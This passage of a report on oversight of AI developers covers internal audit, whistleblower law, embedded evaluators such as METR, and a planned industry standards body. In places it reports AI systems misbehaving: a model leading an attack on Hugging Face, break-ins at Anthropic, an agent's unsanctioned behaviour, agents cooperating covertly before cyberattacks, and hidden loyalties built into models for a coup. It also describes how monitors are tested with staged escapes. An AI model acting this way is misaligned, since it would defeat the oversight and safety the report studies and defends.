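These studies are limited because they chose organisations with good records, so they can't show that less reliable ones lacked the same habits. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a series of near-accidents in the US nuclear forces, which also had an excellent reputation. A carrier's crew also repeats a familiar task hundreds of times, while an AI developer works with something new every few months. A developer that pauses work may also lose customers, a pressure the Navy doesn't face when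 it stops flying for an hour.

### Does it all become paperwork?

Sceptics expect these functions to produce reports that nobody acts on, and they have good evidence from banking. British banks had adopted the three lines model with their regulators' encouragement before the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that the model had blurred responsibility and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

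Employees at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The bank's internal auditors generally judged its controls over sales practices to be effective. They checked whether the bank had procedures for catching misconduct, but did not ask why so many employees were cheating. A regulator later fined the former chief auditor $7 million.

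These cases show that hiring auditors isn't enough, but not that auditors are useless. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015), Matthew Ege found that executives at American companies with better internal audit teams were less likely to commit misconduct such as accounting fraud, even after accounting for the quality of the companies' boards and outside auditors. The audit team's competence seemed to matter most. The study is about a familiar kind of wrongdoing, and the link may exist because well-run companies hire better auditors, but it suggests that developers should worry more about who is on their audit team than about whether they have one.

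Auditors can also choose tests whose results are hard to fake and cannot be hidden by well-written documentation. Suppose they plant 50 staged escapes among a developer's ordinary test runs, and the monitoring system catches 44. The board then knows that the system missed 12%. The sample is small, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%, but even 6% would be alarming if the company had assumed that the system caught everything.

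Directors can apply a similar test to the risk office by asking which decisions it changed in the past year. A list of training runs it delayed and safeguards it rejected is good evidence that it has some influence. If the list is empty, the directors should find out whether the teams have been unusually careful or nobody listens to the risk office.

Even a risk office with real influence has drawbacks. Every check takes time from people who could be improving a model's safety, and a team that expects a fight with the risk office may stop writing things down. The companies that signed the Accord have also left themselves only a few weeks to hire auditors, which favours whichever audit firm can start quickly and ask for least.

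### Limits on leaders' own use of AI

All these functions monitor what staff and models do, but a chief executive with privileged access to the company's best models could also be a danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power over a country, and that the leaders of AI companies are among those who might try.

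Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that people who abuse power have always needed help. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse an order or expose it, but if AI systems can do their work, a leader no longer needs their consent. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are loyal to one person, hidden loyalties that someone has built into a model and that its successors might inherit, and leaders who keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

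Companies can reduce these dangers with controls that other industries already use. They can log every use of their strongest models, including by the chief executive, and keep the logs where the people they cover can't edit them. They can require a second person to authorise the most sensitive uses, such as changing what a model is trained to value or removing its restrictions. Banks do this for large payments, and the US Air Force does it for nuclear weapons. Independent experts can search models for hidden loyalties. Companies can also give the safety team and the board access to the same models as the executives, so they can check what those models can do.

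The scenario is speculative, since no AI company's leader has attempted anything of the kind. Logs also create a record of confidential work that would be useful to a spy, and requiring a second signature can delay an urgent repair. But most of these controls would be worth having anyway. A login system can't distinguish an executive who is misusing their password from an intruder who has stolen it, and requiring a second signature would stop both.

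The controls work only if the second person is free to refuse and whoever reads the logs is free to report what they contain. An internal auditor who finds something alarming about the chief executive must be able to report it to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. At Anthropic, that could be the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at OpenAI, the members of the Foundation's safety committee who hold no commercial post. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder can replace the whole board, so the auditor would have nobody inside the company to go to.

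## Staff who disagree or report wrongdoing

Staff run the tests and read the logs, so they often see a problem before the directors do. An auditor or engineer who can't take a complaint to anyone inside the company can still go to the authorities or resign publicly. Staff are also hard to replace, which gave OpenAI's employees their power over its board in 2023.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. But in 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or ended up with a different job.

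### Why staff stay silent

Business Insider points out that technology companies often pay employees mostly in shares. Employees who leave early give up the shares that haven't yet vested, and those who stay may lose their next promotion if they complain. Loyalty can also discourage staff from speaking out, especially if they think their company's rivals are more reckless and would gain from any scandal.

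Former staff may stay silent mainly for reasons other than money. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR gave three in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter said that confidentiality agreements forbid criticism based on anything a person saw at work, and that developers can also punish critics informally, by cooperating less on research or making life harder for the critics' friends who still work there. The commenter added that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

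### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her description of the terms.

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, he put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

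Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on this. Business Insider noted that he had signed one of them in April 2023, and Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed such documents. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the relevant clause. But Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for Anthropic, accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew.

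Within a week of Piper's first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers and released former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)). Piper believed that Sutskever, the former chief scientist, had a mutual agreement and so was not released.

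One former employee received an email lifting the ban on criticism but was still barred from mentioning that the ban had existed, and had to ask for permission to do so. Piper was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had widely retracted the agreements, because about half a dozen former employees she already knew told her it had released them from theirs.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

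### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

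They asked developers for four promises:

| Request | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no threats to vested equity | OpenAI and Anthropic largely comply; Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Californian law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel; no developer is known to offer the route to an independent body |
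| A culture in which staff can raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets | Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic do so, at their own risk |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No developer is known to have promised this |

Google DeepMind and xAI have said too little about their exit agreements for outsiders to judge whether they meet the first request. The third request depends on how staff expect their managers to react. When Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, criticised the company's legal demands on nonprofits in October 2025, he wrote that he was doing so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

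Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories had called the company reckless without giving many details. The lack of detail makes the letter weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct but better evidence about the agreements, because the signatories said they couldn't safely give details.

### Ruth's complaint

Suppose Ruth tests models for a large developer in San Francisco. In one test, a model gave dangerous help with a biological weapon in nine of 40 attempts, or 22.5%. The company's threshold is 20%. A colleague discarded six of the nine as technical errors, which left three out of 34, or about 9%, and the company published the lower figure. Ruth thinks the six were genuine.

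The table shows whether the law would protect her at each step. The federal column describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| Whom Ruth tells | California (SB 53) | EU law, if she worked in Munich | Federal bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it passes |
| An anonymous channel | Yes; the company must update her every month | Yes; the company must respond within three months, but may not have to accept anonymous reports | Yes, if it passes |
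| The board | Probably; directors see reports from the channel every quarter | Yes | Yes, if it passes |
| A regulator | Yes, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, including the EU's AI Office | Yes, if it passes; also Congress |
| The public | No | Only as a last resort or in an emergency | Not clearly |

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) protects employees who report concerns to their manager if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, as Ruth is. She also needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. A colleague who trains models probably isn't covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports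 of illegal conduct. SB 53 doesn't cover testers who work for an outside contractor.

The law would also help Ruth less if the company had honestly published the results of a test that was far too easy, which could be dangerous but legal. To be protected, she would then have to believe that the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

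EU law covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It protects reports about breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, but generally not warnings about lawful conduct. British and New York law can protect a warning about danger to the public even if nobody has broken a rule. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters may therefore be safer raising such a warning than their colleagues in California.

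If her manager does nothing, Ruth can report anonymously through the internal channel that SB 53 requires. Luskin (2025) thinks the law's whistleblower provisions fall short overall, but praises it for requiring companies to provide this channel and tell staff about their rights. But if only five people knew about the discarded runs, the company could easily guess who had complained.

**The board.** SB 53 requires the company to share complaints with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused of wrongdoing. The directors might therefore not see Ruth's complaint until three months later, after the model's release. She could write to them directly, though the Act doesn't explicitly list directors among the people she may tell.

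Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said that he had been reprimanded for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that it dismissed him over a leak, not because of his security concerns.

Ruth could next go to a regulator by calling the attorney general's hotline. If the company fired her and she sued, she would have to show that her report had probably contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This rule helps employees because employers can nearly always offer another reason for firing someone.

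In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation. SB 53's easier burden of proof might not have helped her, because her concerns were not obviously about catastrophic risk.

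If the developer's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's do, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. It can protect a contractor's staff too. Ruth might use it if the false test result had reached investors, but it would be of little use against a danger the company had disclosed.

**The public.** SB 53 doesn't protect Ruth if she goes to a newspaper. In Munich, she could lawfully do so if she had reported to the authorities and they had failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believed the public faced imminent danger.

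### The federal bill

Grassley's bill would close the biggest gap in Californian law by protecting people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, adding protection for contractors.

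The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that support Grassley's bill. But the bill was still in committee in June 2026, and MeriTalk reported that the Senate had stalled on its version of the defence bill by the time the House passed its own in July. If Congress doesn't pass Grassley's bill by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, senators will have to reintroduce it.

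### Internal policies and how often staff use them

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, with a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. That same month, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist. It also promised a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories not to retaliate against people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities, and to remind staff of their whistleblowing policy every year.

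Readers of a policy can't tell whether staff trust it, and there is hardly any public data on how often developers' staff complain or what happens when they do. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports the office has reviewed, but this won't cover complaints that stay inside a company.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used about 1.2 million internal reports from American companies and found that companies whose staff used the systems more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. This may simply be because well-run companies encourage more reports. Developers may fear that a high number of reports would look bad, but a developer with thousands of employees and no reports should probably suspect that its hotline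 isn't working.

### Public resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he criticised both companies (Huamani, 2026).

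He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right. His warning was a broad judgement about where AI is heading, and outsiders couldn't check it as they could check Ruth's 40 test runs.

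His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Most companies would worry about a senior employee saying this weeks before a share sale, so Hubinger's reply suggests that Anthropic's staff have unusual freedom to criticise the company. It also shows how little that freedom can achieve by itself, because even though Hubinger agreed with the warning, there is no public sign that Anthropic slowed down as a result.

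Coxon had more effect in Washington, at least briefly. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people close to Senate negotiations who said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason for a bipartisan safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for Congress to act, but did not include whistleblower protection in its minimum demands.

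Other staff who resigned have told the public more or less than Coxon did. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, a specific complaint that OpenAI could answer. When Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and quoted poets. Commentators had to guess whether he had left because of compromises on safety, as NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) describes.

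If the most worried employees keep resigning, the staff who remain will be less inclined to object to the next decision. Employees can speak up together without leaving, as the signatories of a July 2026 statement on pacing did, but they still depend on the employer they are criticising.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. The transcripts of Ruth's nine successful attempts might show a terrorist which questions work, and a description of the company's training methods could help a less careful rival catch up.

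Confidentiality also protects honest argument. Researchers who expect their messages to appear in a newspaper will stop writing down half-formed doubts, and a safety team needs those doubts. Ruth could also be wrong. If the six runs really were technical errors, a public accusation would unfairly damage her colleague's reputation.

These arguments support keeping particular information secret. They don't justify a non-disparagement agreement, which can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts, or keeping the information from a regulator. Since 2016 American law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. Again, the immunity doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

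Paul Christiano, who now observes OpenAI's commercial board on behalf of its Foundation, suggested a compromise in 2018. A company would underline certain public statements, and any employee could anonymously attach a public caveat or contradiction to them. Ruth could write under the published result that the testers had excluded six successful attempts, without releasing any transcripts. A mistaken or spiteful employee could cast doubt on a true statement, so the company would need to be able to reply. The former OpenAI employee at METR thought the idea would suit promises to halt development, because staff would probably be the first to know if the company didn't intend to keep them.

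## Outside evaluators and industry standards

The public would learn from an anonymous caveat that someone inside a company disagreed with a statement, but not who was right. Someone outside the company has to examine the evidence to settle that.

Companies can mislead people without lying. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

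A company that expects an outside check also examines its own records more closely. Anthropic found the records of its fourth break-in only while gathering transcripts for METR.

### How much an outsider can see

Evaluators with the least access use the same product as everyone else. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. The testers included the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers.

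Testing before release comes too late for models already in use inside the company, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. The developers decided which private facts METR could publish.

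An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can check | What it can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public model | Whether users can get dangerous answers | Models the company uses only internally |
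| A model before release | What the model can do, sometimes without its safeguards | How staff trained it and already use it |
| The full internal risk report | Whether the company's argument holds together | Evidence the company left out or never collected |
| Internal models and private data | Whether the company's claims about its best models are true | Anything nobody thought to hand over |
| Access like an employee's | Whether people do what the documents describe | Anything a small team has no time to read |

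Outside evaluators need the right tests as well as access. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer at Hugging Face, pointed out in October that an agent consists of a model and the software that lets it act. A weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may underestimate the agent. Solaiman also warned that outsiders can't compare results if every evaluator uses a different method (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

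### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

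| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Broad, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | A separate agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| What the company can remove | Sensitive information in preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information |

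OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. If a model goes on sale during the delay, a warning about it may arrive too late to affect the launch. A fixed limit of, say, two weeks would give OpenAI time to repair a security flaw without letting it hold back findings until they are out of date.

Four specialists can see more than a single team of generalists can, and OpenAI would find it harder to put pressure on all of them. But a danger can lie outside all of their scopes. An assessor who studies deception may notice that nobody is watching a particular training cluster and have no right to look further. METR's broader access at Anthropic avoids this problem, but it makes the public depend heavily on six people from one organisation.

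Outside evaluators have already found serious weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI during short visits. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported in October that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI and found more.

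Evaluators can be a security risk because a group with access to several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

No American law requires either company to keep its embedded evaluators. A company that disliked their findings could let an agreement lapse or decline to widen its scope, and would mainly lose some goodwill.

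### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government officials who work full-time inside America's largest banks. Their positions are similar, but their powers are very different. Bank examiners can demand any record and question a bank's officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its executives, and obstructing an examination is a federal crime. If an Anthropic manager refused to give METR a document, METR could complain, make the refusal public or leave.

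METR's one advantage over American bank examiners is that it can tell the public what it thinks. The examiners' ratings are confidential, and a bank may not disclose its own. Examiners can work in secret because the law protects their access. METR relies mostly on publicity, so Anthropic's right to redact matters more than the same right would for a bank.

The difference in staff numbers is also large. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. They still didn't stop the bank's London traders from losing roughly $6 billion that year.

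Oversight powers don't help much if nobody uses them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. METR can't enforce its warnings, so they need to go to a body that can act on them, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

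### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, includes the claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The argument has eight parts, most of which belong to three lines of defence:

- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do great harm unnoticed.
- Severe misalignment is unlikely, judging from earlier models, from how Anthropic trained the current ones and from tests of their behaviour.
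- If a model were misaligned anyway, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic was less sure of this for a model with hidden bad aims in every situation, and called prevention only "somewhat likely".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR. They read the internal version of the report and nothing else, and described their review as relatively lightweight. The review predated the new access terms. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part, but did neither, and its comments led to only minor changes.

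Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A hypothetical example shows why the reason matters as much as the conclusion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is badly misaligned, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would miss it. If the three are independent, the overall risk is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5). If a later model has a 90% chance of being capable enough, the overall risk is 18 times higher, at 4.5%, even though its alignment and safeguards are no worse. METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore applied only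 to the models of July 2026, and Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to make its next models more capable.

The internal version also contained examples, withheld from the public one, that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them. But redacting for security tends to remove unfavourable findings about safeguards and keep favourable ones, so a published report can look too reassuring even if nobody at the company intended it to.

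### Anthropic's pace of research

The public and private texts can also be compared on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public in August that the effect was large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

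Anthropic's safety framework uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold for further precautions. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers were entitled to know how close the figure was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

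METR then tried to measure the acceleration itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It took no money from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

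METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the multiple fell to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

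Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check its reasoning.

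### The planned standards body

If every developer chooses its own evaluators and terms, the public can't easily compare the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a common body to set the rules. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the idea first became public on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

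Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They first wanted it to have federal oversight but have since decided to go ahead without that, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of late September, they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, whom the signatories of the White House Accord have separately promised to hire. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan didn't set out any enforcement powers.

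The plan changed after a draft executive order failed. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support within the Trump administration. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new oversight, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

The same article lists people the working group considered as leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who led science policy in the Biden White House. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation were possible scientific advisers. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list.

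In September, the working group still hadn't decided whether the body would test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre, which some members thought had too few resources. The group also hadn't decided how membership would work or who would have to join. It didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to smaller competitors, who would have little say in rules written by the three market leaders.

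If the companies also follow FINRA's example on funding, members will pay for the body through fees. This would give it a steady income, but if membership is voluntary, a member that pays a large share of the budget could threaten to leave.

### How self-regulation has worked elsewhere

FINRA is a private body, but American law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. It can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. Its record is still mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used records that FINRA publishes and found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs over it, 44% found another job in the industry within a year.

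Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every plant and grade it. The grades are secret, but the institute tells utilities' chief executives how their peers did, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The government also tightened regulation after the accident, so the decline wasn't due to the institute alone.

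Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the federal regulator worked together. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left. The institute's private criticism became much harder to ignore once the government had shown that it would shut down a reactor.

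Chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a voluntary programme without such backing, after the Bhopal disaster. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. The programme had no effective way to punish members at the time, so poor performers could join to improve their reputations. If the AI authority opens without enforcement powers or government backing, it will resemble Responsible Care more closely than FINRA.

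AI developers share one of the nuclear industry's incentives, since a disaster at one company would bring public anger on all of them. But American utilities mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by sharing what they learned. The three AI companies compete for the same customers, and each would help judge its rivals' models.

### The government-run alternative

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal modelled on nuclear and bank supervision, would put federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities during development. The examiners would look only at national security risks and would stay out of business decisions and content moderation. Within six months, government agencies would also publish a scale of hazard levels with the safeguards each requires.

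Such examiners would be harder for a company to send away, but they would also be open to political pressure, a real worry for Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War. Government can be secretive too. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. If outsiders can't read a standard, an evaluator can't show them that a company has met it. Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open, and published its own report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's testing of Claude Mythos 5.

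The federal government hasn't left the companies entirely to regulate themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, see the AI task force's order to report incidents as a striking assertion of authority, coming only weeks after the president endorsed self-regulation. Self-regulation and government oversight can also be combined, with private evaluators doing most of the technical work and a public agency guaranteeing their access. In July, before the companies dropped federal oversight from their plan, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the success of a FINRA-style body would depend on the design choices made at the start.

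### Public ratings

Rating companies is the only form of outside scrutiny that can be done without their permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers governance and accountability, along with subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The latest edition, from July 2026, found little independent review even at the leading companies.

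A company can score well on governance but poorly on handling the danger that governance is supposed to reduce. In July 2025 the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic an A− for governance and accountability, but a D for its plans to control very advanced AI. No company scored above a D for such plans.

Like SaferAI, the institute's reviewers rely largely on what companies publish or tell them. Ratings therefore work best for identifying what a company hasn't promised, while an embedded evaluator is better placed to check whether the company keeps its promises.

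### Who pays the evaluator

The best evidence about auditors who depend on their clients comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the state's environmental regulator. For one group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories they audited then cut their pollution.

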